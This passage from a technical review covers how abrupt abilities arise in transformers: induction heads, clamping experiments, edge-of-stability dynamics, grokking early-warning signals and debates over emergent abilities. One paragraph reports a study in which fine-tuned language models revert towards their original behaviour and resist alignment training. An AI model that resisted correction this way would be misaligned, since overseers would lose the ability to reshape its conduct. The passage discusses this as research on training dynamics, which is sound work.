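Most of these experiments study a mechanism that lets a transformer continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. It needs two attention heads in different layers. The first marks each word piece with the piece that came before it. The second, called the induction head, looks for an earlier piece marked with the current piece and makes the network more likely to predict that earlier piece next. For example, if a story has mentioned the Dursleys and the network has just read "urs" again, the induction head finds the earlier "leys", which is marked with "urs", and predicts it. This also works on random strings, because the pattern comes from the text rather than from training.

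Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, a network's use of earlier text, as the loss on the 50th word piece of a text minus the loss on the 500th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion word pieces of training, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4, where it stayed. At 0.4, the network typically gives the correct piece about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as near the start. Induction heads, which copy from earlier text, formed in the same window. Some predictions got worse, as expected from copying. For example, after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", the network gave the first "Mrs Potter" a lower probability than it had before the change.

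The two changes might have a common cause. For example, the network might be learning at that point to combine its layers, which would help with many things besides copying. Olsson and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. They also had only about 15 checkpoints for each large model.

They therefore supplied the part that the induction head normally has to wait for. An attention head finds a piece by comparing the current piece with a "key" for each earlier one, and they let each head mix neighbouring keys:

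new key = s × (key of this piece) + (1 − s) × (key of the piece before),

where the network learns s, a number between 0 and 1. One layer is then enough for induction. One-layer networks, which normally never show the jump, now did, and deeper networks showed it earlier. This is good evidence that the missing first step had been holding the ability back. It differs from the water tank in that the networks had the help from the start of training and still had to learn to use it. Olsson and colleagues also removed induction heads from small trained networks. In those made only of attention layers, nearly all in-context learning disappeared.

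### Three parts that wait for one another

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) investigates the cause of the jump itself. Each prompt gave a two-layer transformer two handwritten characters with labels, then repeated one of the characters, and the network had to output its label. The labels changed from prompt to prompt, so memorising them didn't help. At first the network chose at random between the two labels in the prompt and was right half the time. After a plateau, its accuracy rose quickly to 99.99%.

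They then repeated the training with parts of the computation "clamped", or held at their finished values from the first step. The results separate three parts:

- noting which piece came before;
- matching the current character to the earlier one;
- copying the label to the output.

With nothing clamped, the jump took about 200,000 training steps. Clamping only the first head's attention to the previous piece hardly changed this time. Clamping everything the first layer does cut it to about 75,000 steps, and clamping the copying cut it to about 50,000. When only one part was left to learn, the loss fell smoothly, or nearly so, from the start.

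Singh and colleagues explain this with a model that learns three numbers that are multiplied together, like the weights of a three-layer linear network. Fixing one number at its final value makes the plateau much shorter, as in a two-layer network, and fixing two removes it, as in a single-layer network. The mathematics is exact for this model, and the clamped transformers behaved similarly.

Which component the network learns last depends on the task. Adding more characters slowed only the matching, and adding more labels slowed only the copying. Both changes delayed the jump, and the full network's learning curve alone would not have shown which component was responsible. Thelen and Smith similarly claim that an infant's slowest component can determine when a skill appears, but researchers cannot test this by giving an infant one finished component and letting the others develop.

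These experiments also show that removing a part can understate its contribution. The trained network had eight heads in its second layer, and removing any one of them barely changed accuracy. Even without the strongest head, accuracy was about 98%. But that head alone also reached about 98%, so it was useful, and the other heads compensated when it was removed.

A transformer has thousands of weights or more, but a sudden gain in its capability may depend on only a few combinations of them. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved that in a simplified transformer and task, training stays within 19 dimensions, and they found that three of these account for the induction head's emergence. Dynamic systems theorists look for small sets of variables like this, which they call collective variables. In this model, the training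 time before the induction head emerges grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length. Zucchet, D'Angelo and Lampinen (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, found in a related model that shorter sequences and more repetition in the data make the jump happen earlier.

### Suppressing attention to grammar

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in blanked-out words in English text. Some of its attention heads come to link grammatically connected words, such as a verb and its object. This pattern appeared abruptly in all three of their training runs. Soon afterwards, the network began to improve on a grammar test that requires choosing acceptable sentences over unacceptable ones.

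To test whether the improvement depended on the pattern, they added a term to the loss that either penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically connected words. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were as follows.

| Attention to grammatical connections | Loss | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
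| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for handling complex grammar. That is a little strong, since networks in which the pattern was suppressed still scored 67%, and guessing would score 50%. The penalty was also still in force during testing, so the lower score does not show whether the pattern is needed to learn grammar or only to use it. Rewarding the pattern did not improve grammar, so the ordinary network was not held back by having too little of it.

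Other experiments varied when the researchers lifted the penalty. Networks under the penalty found another strategy at around step 6,000. If the researchers lifted the penalty well before then, the grammatical pattern appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. If they lifted it much later, the pattern never appeared suddenly. They infer that the two strategies compete, and that a network which has settled on one may not acquire the other. The small benefit of early suppression faded with longer training.

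### Larger models with less copying

Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models too. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested a consequence of this idea in a model with a billion weights. The researchers left a word piece out of the loss if it and the piece before it had already appeared together in the text. This excluded 31.7% of the training text from the loss and removed most of the reward for copying.

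After 5,000 steps, the altered model could continue a repeated random sequence 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control model that ignored the same number of pieces, chosen at random, scored 93.5%, so having less training material did not cause the drop. The abrupt change also disappeared. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads suddenly became strong at finding the place to copy from, while in the altered model only one head became strong at this, and it took about 1,800 steps.

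However, the model still learned tasks whose answers it could not copy. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", for example, it has to supply "Cairo". Across 34 such tasks it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers kept the answer out of the examples, it scored 22.1%, against 15.1% for the ordinary model. Both models began to improve at about the same point in training. The sudden arrival of copying was therefore not a prerequisite for these other abilities.

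By the end of training, the altered model had about a third of the ordinary model's accuracy at copying, so a small amount of induction might still be necessary. The main comparison also uses only one seed, although two further seeds and a pair of models with 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, help explain why Olsson and colleagues found such a close connection. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights and compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. Removing function vector heads greatly reduced performance on tasks taught by a few examples. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads did little more harm than removing random ones, as long as the function vector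 heads were kept. But the measure Olsson and colleagues used in 2022, the difference in loss between early and late pieces, depends more on induction heads in most of these models, so much of the sudden gain they found was probably in the ability to copy.

Many function vector heads behave like induction heads earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps the network learn the more complex function vector mechanism. Function vector heads still formed in the model that Şahin and colleagues trained, which counts against a strong version of this idea.

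Induction heads matter when a task requires copying or continuing a pattern exactly. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance on an artificial sequence task. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a separate set of heads that copy whole words by meaning. When the researchers removed the ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word. "In-context learning" therefore covers several abilities with partly different components, much as "walking" covers balance, strength and alternating steps.

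Training a network on more copying doesn't reliably help either. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed repeated strings of 20 random word pieces into the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion weights. This did not consistently improve performance on tasks taught by examples, and at a billion weights the model trained only on natural text did best on one set of these tasks. Removing that model's strongest induction heads lowered its score on the set by 19.5%, compared with 14.5% for the model also trained on repeated strings. Sabry and Belz conclude that a mechanism can be present without the network depending on it. Their removal results are noisy, though, since removing random heads improved one of the smallest models by 17%. They also examined the heads only at the end of training, so the experiment can't show whether the added copying made the jump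 happen earlier.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, did change its timing, in a language model with 3 million weights. They first estimated how strongly each part of the network responds when a given word piece counts for slightly more in training. In their notation,

change in the network = χ × change in the data,

where χ is a table of these responses. Working backwards from a desired change in the network gives the change in the data that should produce it. Giving more weight to the pieces most closely tied to the induction circuit made the circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. The method comes from singular learning theory's Bayesian learner, so it is also some evidence that the theory can guide ordinary training.

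### Learning from the prompt and learning in the weights

A trained transformer can use a prompt within a fraction of a second without changing its weights, whereas training changes the weights over millions of examples. During training, the weights determine how the network uses a prompt, and its errors on that prompt determine the next change to the weights.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) made reading a label from the prompt compete with remembering it from training. They again used handwritten characters, but each of 12,800 characters now kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize it. Every prompt also included a labelled example of the character in question, so the network could instead read the label there.

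Swapping the two labels in the prompt tested whether the network was following the prompt or recalling labels from training. Early in training, it followed the prompt. Later, it gave the label it had learned, even though the prompt now attached that label to the other character. This later strategy still depended partly on the prompt, because the network could recall a label only if it appeared somewhere in the prompt. Both strategies were present between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, as the network steadily shifted towards memory.

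Infants in the A-not-B task face a similar conflict between what they have just seen and what they have done before. As infants get older, they increasingly follow the recent cue, whereas this network increasingly followed its history. This is only an analogy, because the infant's habit forms in minutes and the network's forms over millions of examples.

The two strategies, reading from the prompt and relying on memory, share the network's second layer but compete for the first. First-layer heads support prompt-reading when they attend to the previous item and memory when they attend to the current one. When Singh and colleagues trained a network on data that only prompt-reading could solve, it went through a long plateau before improving. It learned quickly if they gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up relying on memory. The memory strategy, which develops more slowly,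 therefore helps prompt-reading to appear before replacing it.

They suspected that prompt-reading fades because it is slightly less accurate than remembering the label. The example in the prompt was usually a different drawing of the same character, which made it harder to match, while the remembered label never varied. When they made the two drawings identical, prompt-reading lasted in both the small network and one with 12 layers. This is a strong test because they predicted the effect from a simple mathematical model of the competition and then produced it by changing only the data.

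Training history can also temporarily change which strategy a network uses. When networks were trained first on data that only the memory strategy could solve and then on the ordinary data, prompt-reading appeared for a while only if the switch came early. But the networks ended up using the memory strategy whether the switch was early or late, so this is not hysteresis in the sense of two lasting states under the same conditions.

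### Composed skills and hidden parts

A skill with several components can seem to appear suddenly merely because a test gives credit only when all of them work. Chen and colleagues recount a chess example in which only large language models could find a checkmating move, but among smaller models the ability to suggest legal moves improved steadily with size. In the clamping experiments, by contrast, each component also developed more slowly while the others were missing. A researcher can distinguish these cases by supplying the other components during training and checking whether the remaining one develops faster. The chess result does not include that test, and it compares models of different sizes, not one model over time.

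Newborn stepping also raised the possibility that an ability exists before or after anyone can observe it. Experiments by Singh and colleagues in 2025 provide a close parallel. The researchers took checkpoints from the period when the network read labels from the prompt, and replaced the second layer with the one from the end of training, when the network no longer did so. The combined network still read from the prompt, with no further training. The finished network therefore still had most of what the lost behaviour required, and the change was in the first layer. Unlike an infant in a water tank, who already has every part needed for stepping, the finished network needed its earlier first layer to read from the prompt again.

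Before training, there is much less to find, only a slight head start that falls well short of a hidden ability. Şahin and colleagues gave a network with random weights the output of one layer from a partly trained model, which included a record of the previous word piece. The best score for finding the place to copy from rose at once from 0.076 to 0.122, while mature heads exceed 0.8. Some of the heads that responded most were among the strongest at the end of training.

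Function vectors come closer to revealing a hidden ability. Adding such a vector to a model's internal activity can make the model perform a task without any examples in the prompt. But researchers extract the vector while the model is reading examples of the task, so an ordinary prompt with examples would already have revealed the ability.

### A training objective without a blueprint

Thelen and Smith's claim that no part of a developing system contains the plan for its development is harder to test in neural networks. Training calculates every weight update from an explicit objective, and infants have no obvious equivalent.

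The training objective scores only a model's predictions and doesn't require induction heads. The models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) have a built-in component for copying. They copied better than ordinary models, but in a test on short sequences they developed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. In the 2024 experiments by Singh and colleagues, any one of the second layer's eight heads could learn the task when the other seven were switched off throughout training. What each part comes to do depends on what the other parts already do, which is close to what Thelen and Smith mean by self-organisation. But we would expect the same results if gradient descent simply uses whatever lowers the loss, so they don't favour dynamic systems theory over that simpler account.

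The training objective may not determine which solution a network learns. Wang and Murfet trained transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets, using examples where counting the opening and closing brackets also gave perfect answers. Some networks learned to check the nesting and others learned to count. They shifted the proportion of networks that learned each method by changing how often particular near-miss sequences appeared.

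## Perturbing training to look for attractors and early warnings

To find an attractor, a researcher has to push a network off its path, continue the same training, and see whether it returns. The experiments with clamped parts and altered data changed what a network had to learn, so they didn't test for this. The mathematics of training limits what a network could return to.

### What training can return to

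Gradient flow is an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no noise. If g is the slope of the loss L, the weights w follow dw/dt = −g, and the loss changes at the rate

dL/dt = g · dw/dt = −|g|².

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) start from this equation to analyze learning curves in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*. Since a square can't be negative, the loss falls until the slope is zero. The weights can therefore never return to a setting they have left, which rules out stable rhythms like the alternation of two fingers. Only minima can attract the network from all sides.

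The best settings often form a curve, however, as in the two-layer linear network, where only the product of the weights p and q matters. Suppose the target product is 1 and the network has settled at p = q = 1. If someone then raises p to 1.2, gradient flow moves the weights to about p = 1.115 and q = 0.897, because it keeps p² − q² constant. The product is 1 again but the weights have not returned to their old values, so the attractor is the whole curve rather than any single point on it.

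Weight decay changes this because a penalty of (β/2)(p² + q²) makes the difference p² − q² shrink in proportion to e^(−2βt), which moves the network along the curve towards p = q. If β is 0.01, an error in the output fades over about half a time unit, while a displacement along the curve fades over about 50 units. A researcher who checked only the output would think the network had recovered long before its weights stopped moving.

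Noise from random batches makes the weights wander along such curves and sometimes carries them over a barrier. It may also keep them circulating. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, describe SGD training as having a continuing flow of probability through weight space, which exact gradient flow would not allow.

### The edge of stability

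Steps of finite size can make a minimum unstable. If the loss across a valley is Sx²/2, one step of gradient descent turns x into (1 − ηS)x, where η is the learning rate and S is the curvature, or sharpness. With η = 0.01 and S = 190, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so the network bounces from side to side as it settles. With S = 210, the factor is −1.1, and the bounces grow nearly sevenfold in 20 steps. The minimum becomes unstable when S exceeds 2/η, which is 200 here.

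*Rod Flow* (2026) illustrates how gradient descent differs from gradient flow with the loss √(1 + (xy)²), whose minima lie along the axes. At a minimum on the x-axis, the sharpness is x². Gradient flow would settle at x = 5, where the sharpness is 25. Gradient descent with η = 0.1 has a stability threshold of 20, so it bounces until it reaches a flatter minimum. If the learning rate is then lowered, the network stays at that point, which is still a minimum. The learning rate is therefore a control parameter here, and its past values affect where the network ends up.

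In most networks, the sharpness rises during training until it reaches the threshold. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) shows this in an image-recognition network trained with a learning rate of 0.01. Its sharpness reached 200 at about step 2,900, the weights began to oscillate, and the loss went up. Then the sharpness dropped below 200, the oscillations died down, and the sharpness stayed close to 200 for the rest of training. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

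To explain the drop, suppose the sharpness depends on another weight y, so that the loss is S(y)x²/2. The slope in the direction of y is S′(y)x²/2, so larger bounces in x make gradient descent push y harder towards lower sharpness. A fast oscillation thus holds back a slow increase in sharpness, which is the kind of interaction across timescales that dynamic systems theorists look for in children. *Edge Flow* (2026) adds that the size of the bounces lags behind the sharpness, which makes the sharpness overshoot and then settle in shrinking swings. The sharpness keeps returning to one value, as it would to an attractor, although the weights keep moving.

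Training can become unstable without a new ability appearing. Cohen and colleagues derived an equation for the smoothed path of the weights, and the loss along that path falls steadily even while the measured loss goes up and down. A burst of instability in a loss curve is therefore weak evidence that a capability is about to change. Their equation covers training on all the examples at once, though researchers have seen similar behaviour with random batches.

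### Splitting one run into two

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Jonathan Frankle and colleagues tested stability by copying a partly trained network and training the two copies with different data orders and random image alterations. They then mixed the weights of the two finished networks in varying proportions and looked for a barrier, a rise in error at intermediate mixtures.

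A barrier between two runs shows that they ended in separate regions, but they may still have learned the same thing. In the two-weight network, the loss halfway between the settings (1, 1) and (1.115, 0.897) is below 0.00001, so they lie in one connected region. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) also give the same output, but there is a barrier between them, because at the halfway point both weights are zero and the loss is 0.5.

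Standard vision networks become stable early in training, according to a summary of the results in *Model Merging* (2026), and after that, copies trained with different noise end in the same linearly connected region. This is quite close to Waddington's picture, in which a small push decides the outcome before the valleys branch but not afterwards. However, the copies can end at different points in the region, so this is not a return to the old path.

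Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the random differences by giving both copies the same batches in the same order, then nudged the weights of one copy once. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies reliably to different regions. Later, the same nudge had no such effect, although a large enough one still did. Using a wider or shallower network, or raising the learning rate more gradually at the start, reduced the early sensitivity but did not fully remove it. The distance between copies did not grow exponentially the way it does in a textbook chaotic system, so the "butterfly effect" is partly an analogy.

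Networks pretrained on another task were orders of magnitude more stable than networks with random weights. But more pretraining made some language models less stable, so commitment to one region does not always increase with training.

These experiments track whole networks rather than particular abilities. A direct test of a sudden gain would split a run into two copies shortly before the gain, and again shortly after. If the gain determines which valley the network ends in, only the copies split before it should end up in different valleys. The test would also have to continue training after the disturbance. Lin and colleagues measure "attraction basins" by adding noise to a trained network's weights and inputs, but the amount of noise a network tolerates doesn't show whether further training would bring it back.

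### Temporary damage and reversion after fine-tuning

A disturbance can also last for a while. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019), Achille, Rovere and Soatto trained image-recognition networks on blurred pictures and then switched to sharp ones. If the blur came early and lasted long enough, the networks never fully caught up. Later blurring or a period of upside-down pictures did little lasting harm. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), Kleinman, Achille and Soatto found similar critical periods in linear networks, so these periods don't require biology or even nonlinear units. The effects depended on the number of layers and the structure of the data.

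The lasting deficit shows that training history matters even when the final conditions are identical. Testing for hysteresis would require gradually increasing and decreasing the blur, which this experiment did not do.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, is another way to test for attractors. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that fine-tuned models tend to revert towards the behaviour of their original training when fine-tuned again. The newer behaviour weakened quickly at first, then much more slowly once a model was near its original behaviour. The tendency was stronger in larger models and in models originally trained on more data.

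The second round of fine-tuning itself perturbs the network, so the apparent return to the original behaviour may not be evidence of an attractor. The network also learned the original behaviour from far more data, which could explain why the newer behaviour weakens first. Further training on examples that favour neither behaviour would be a cleaner test, because any return would then have to come from the network's own stability.

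### What should change before a jump

If an ability appears because a stable state is losing its stability, the system should first start to recover more slowly from disturbances, which is called critical slowing down. The effects of random disturbances then accumulate, so measurements vary more and each one resembles the last more closely. Children about to improve at analogies answered more slowly and less consistently, but this was at most indirect evidence of critical slowing down.

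These signs do not always appear. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019) describes systems in which the valley becomes narrower and steeper before the switch, so variation and the resemblance between successive values both fall. The edge of stability is a different exception. When each step multiplies a displacement by −0.9, the displacement takes about 7 steps to halve. At −0.99, it takes 69. Recovery has slowed, but successive values lie on opposite sides of the valley, so a program that looks for growing resemblance between them would miss the change.

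Researchers could distinguish between the possible causes of a sudden gain by slightly perturbing the network at a series of checkpoints and continuing the training. Near a saddle point, the effect of the perturbation can grow. In a minimum that is about to disappear, the effect fades slowly. In a minimum that the network can escape only through noise, it fades at the usual rate until the escape, so there is no warning.

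Researchers have also reported other kinds of slowing. In the solvable model of *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, slowing near a critical point delays generalisation. That point depends on the training data, which stay fixed during a run, so the slowing does not build up as a warning. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) measures how long generated text takes to settle into a steady proportion of proper nouns. By training step 512, settling took longest when the model's word choices were moderately random. This slowing occurs over the length of a text, not in the network's recovery during training.

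Liu and Wang report a peak in fluctuations around step 100 in networks learning to recognise handwritten digits, as correlated neurons joined into one large group. They call this a second-order, or continuous, phase transition. But the effect faded in larger networks, whereas a strict phase transition should get sharper as the system grows. By step 100 the average loss had fallen from above 2.22 to below 0.4, so the peak accompanied the improvement rather than preceding it.

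### Warning signs found afterwards

Notsawo and colleagues tried to predict grokking from oscillations in the first 400 training steps. They trained networks on modular addition with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and compared the strength of these oscillations with accuracy on new examples after 10,000 steps. Their main evidence is that maps of the two quantities look alike, and they don't give a rate of hits or false alarms. They also counted a network as grokking whenever it generalised, even without a delay. Since learning rate and weight decay affect both quantities, the maps can't show whether oscillations would predict which of two runs with the same settings will generalise.

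Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, measured the curvature of the loss by taking one training step on batch A and then one on batch B, and comparing the result with taking the steps in the opposite order from the same starting weights. The farther apart the two resulting sets of weights are, relative to the size of the steps, the more curved the loss is. In all 12 runs that grokked modular arithmetic at the main setting, the measure rose above ten times its starting level 600 to 1,600 steps before accuracy on new examples reached 90%.

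But it also rose to 30 to 50 times its starting level on two tasks that the networks never learned. In the networks that generalised, it eventually passed 500 times its starting level. That separates the two groups perfectly in hindsight, but their curves overlapped early on, when a warning would have been useful.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, extended the test to translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and to tracking the depth of nested brackets. The sign appeared before generalisation in 11 of the 12 command runs that grokked, and in all 15 of the bracket runs in the detailed results. But it did not indicate when a network would generalise. At one learning rate, three bracket networks showed the sign at steps 1,000, 9,000 and 13,500, and generalised at steps 44,000, 32,000 and 29,000 respectively.

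Xu also found that the length of the warning closely follows the time at which a network groks, with an R-squared of 0.99 on the command task. This fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the length of the warning is the grokking time minus the time of the sign, which is nearly the grokking time itself if the sign comes early. Nobody can use the relation in advance, because it requires knowing when the network groks.

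The pushes Xu gave to networks are more informative. On modular addition, repeated pushes 50 to 500 times the size of a normal step made no difference, and all 27 runs generalised at around step 3,200. These networks evidently absorbed the pushes, and stronger pushes did not free them sooner from any trap. On the bracket task, one push cut the time to generalise from about 2,900 steps to 1,500. On the command task, a push kept the network from generalising within the time allowed.

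Xu reports that milder, repeated noise sped up learning on the command task by 32% compared with the fastest undisturbed network. The step counts don't support this, since learning with the noise took 8,500 steps, only 11% fewer than the 9,500 given for that undisturbed network. In the main set of runs, three undisturbed networks with the same learning rate needed only 6,500 to 7,200 steps.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) estimates how many steps remain before grokking. It uses spectral entropy, which falls as a network comes to rely on fewer directions, and takes the remaining time to be proportional to

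(entropy − threshold)^1.65.

The formula explains 54% of the variation in 1,428 measurements, but these all come from 10 runs that grokked, so they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. The paper reports an average warning of about 12,000 steps, counted from when the prediction first came within 20% of the true value, which can be identified only by someone who already knows that value. The paper also compares the exponent to critical slowing down, but under this formula the entropy gap closes faster as it shrinks, with the first half taking 68% of the remaining time and the second half 32%.

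### Forecasts tested on new runs

A forecast needs a rule that researchers fix before they see the outcome, and runs without a transition so that they can count false alarms. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) came closer to this in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*. They tracked the probabilities that a network gave to the correct answers and fitted a linear model to how these changed within each short stretch of training. The alarm went off when the linear model's error exceeded ten times its usual level in two consecutive stretches.

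On new random seeds, the alarm preceded grokking in four of the five runs that grokked, by a median of 1,068 steps. It also went off in six of the 12 runs that did not grok, so only four of its ten alarms were correct. With the threshold lowered to five times the usual level and no requirement for two stretches in a row, the alarm caught all five grokking runs but also went off in 11 of the 12 others. On another set of seeds, the original rule gave neither correct nor false alarms.

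They also perturbed networks during training, which makes this one of the closest approaches to a recovery test. The same noise pushed a network about three times as far off course when the linear rule was failing as when it fitted well (0.090 against 0.029 at one noise level). Networks near the transition seem more fragile, but the comparison covers only nine runs at each noise level and measures how far a network moved over a short period, not how long it took to recover. A network might also react more strongly because it was already changing quickly, not because it was about to lose a stable state.

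The best forecasts so far rely on knowing how the ability works. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random seeds. Howe set an alarm to go off when an attention head that looks at the previous token, the first step of induction, reached a fixed strength. The order of the alarms closely matched the order in which the networks learned to copy (rank correlation 0.977), and the median warning was 975 steps. An alarm based on the loss ranked the networks equally well but typically gave only 50 steps of warning.

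Howe then fixed the rule in advance, predicting that copying would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The prediction was right for all 10 networks with a different width and less repetition in the data, and for nine of 10 trained on a different language. But halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between alarm and copying. Across 80 runs, the alarm came a median of 84% of the way to the step where copying appeared, so Howe changed the rule to predict copying at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm's step number. For an alarm at step 5,000, that is between steps 5,550 and 6,800. The new rule was right for all five networks in a test with a new learning rate.

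False alarms depended on the language. In the original language, the alarm never went off in the 10 networks that had no repeated text to learn copying from. Howe then built a language in which the previous word piece also helped with other predictions, and the same alarm went off in all 10 networks that could not learn to copy. These false alarms disappeared when the alarm also required a small improvement in copying at the same moment. In the original language, however, early improvement in copying was, on its own, almost uncorrelated with timing (correlation −0.03).

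More general signals did worse in Howe's 466 grokking runs. On arithmetic, no method kept false alarms to 5% or less, because permanently stuck networks showed stronger signs of progress than networks about to succeed. A measure based only on the network's internal activity at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but failed on new runs. It had mostly detected which networks Howe had altered.

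Howe's successful forecasts concern one ability, copying, in small networks and do not depend on critical slowing down. The alarm detects a component the network needs before it can copy, so it could work equally well whether the network then learns to copy by escaping a saddle or through the loss of a stable state.

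## Sudden gains in language models across checkpoints, sizes and random seeds

Howe's networks had to learn one artificial language, while a large language model learns many abilities from ordinary text. Researchers first noticed sudden gains in these models by comparing finished models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which smaller models did no better than guessing and larger ones did much better. GPT-3, for example, could add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion weights, but managed four- and five-digit numbers only at 175 billion. The paper called these abilities emergent, argued that extrapolating from smaller models could not have predicted them, and described the change as a phase transition, in the loose sense.

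### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps that each succeed or fail independently, and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. Its chance of getting credit is then its chance of getting a single step right, raised to the tenth power.

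| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

Success on each step rises by the same amount from row to row, but the score for the whole task stays near zero and then rises sharply. A short test exaggerates the effect. A model with a true score of 0.1% will get every question wrong on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, so it will seem to lack the ability.

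This explanation fits a well-known example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the debate, reports accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion weights, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If the answer has three equally hard digits, accuracy on a single digit is the cube root of these figures, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. Single-digit accuracy then rises by 64 percentage points per tenfold increase in size between the first two models and by 44 between the last two, so the improvement doesn't speed up. There is also no model between 13 and 175 billion weights, and a gap that wide can make a gradual rise look like a step, as monthly visits did for infants' motor skills.

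Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted the wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. Using longer tests, they showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that more than 92% of the abilities that annotators had labelled emergent appeared under just two scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the right option gets the highest probability. With four options, raising the probability of the right one from 0.24 to 0.28 can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

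Berti and colleagues reasonably object that counting wrong digits is a poor measure of arithmetic. If the right answer is 9724, a model that gives 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. The count can still show that a model's answers were improving before its accuracy rose. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a jump in an all-or-nothing score is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model. As *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out, they don't say that researchers should avoid such scores. All-or-nothing scores are still useful to anyone who needs a sum to be exactly right.

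### Jumps under smoother scores

Wei and colleagues had raised the scoring problem themselves. On six emergent tasks, they found that the loss improved even for small models whose accuracy stayed close to chance. But Berti and colleagues report that Wei's team also found tasks, including modular arithmetic and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, on which performance rose sharply even when answers could earn partial credit.

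*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the explanation on checkpoints of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights, using two large sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. Besides accuracy, the researchers measured the probability of the right option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. All three scores improved sharply once the loss in pretraining, the main training on general text, fell below a threshold. The researchers therefore proposed defining an emergent ability by loss instead of size, as an ability that only models with a lower loss have.

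So the choice of score can't fully explain the results on these tests. But a gain that begins at a threshold in the loss may still be gradual over time. The loss falls very slowly late in training, so a gain that takes a large part of the run can fit into a narrow range of loss. The loss also doesn't fully determine what a model can do. Berti and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically on other tasks.

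A sharp change can also depend on the training data. Gu and others mixed invented biographies into text from the web. When the biographies made up less than a certain share of the mixture, a model memorised almost none of them, even if it saw each fact thousands of times. The change appeared in the loss as well as in all-or-nothing scores. The control parameter here is the data mixture, not training time.

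### Hundreds of runs at each size

Researchers usually draw these curves from a single training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers, using 200 random seeds at each size, and to count, using 250. The addition networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. The counting networks trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60.

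At many model sizes, the runs split into a cluster that mostly failed and a cluster that mostly succeeded. A curve that plots one run per size jumps where neighbouring points come from different clusters and looks smooth where they come from the same one. On the counting task, with the same data and settings, one seed produced a sudden jump and another produced a nearly straight line.

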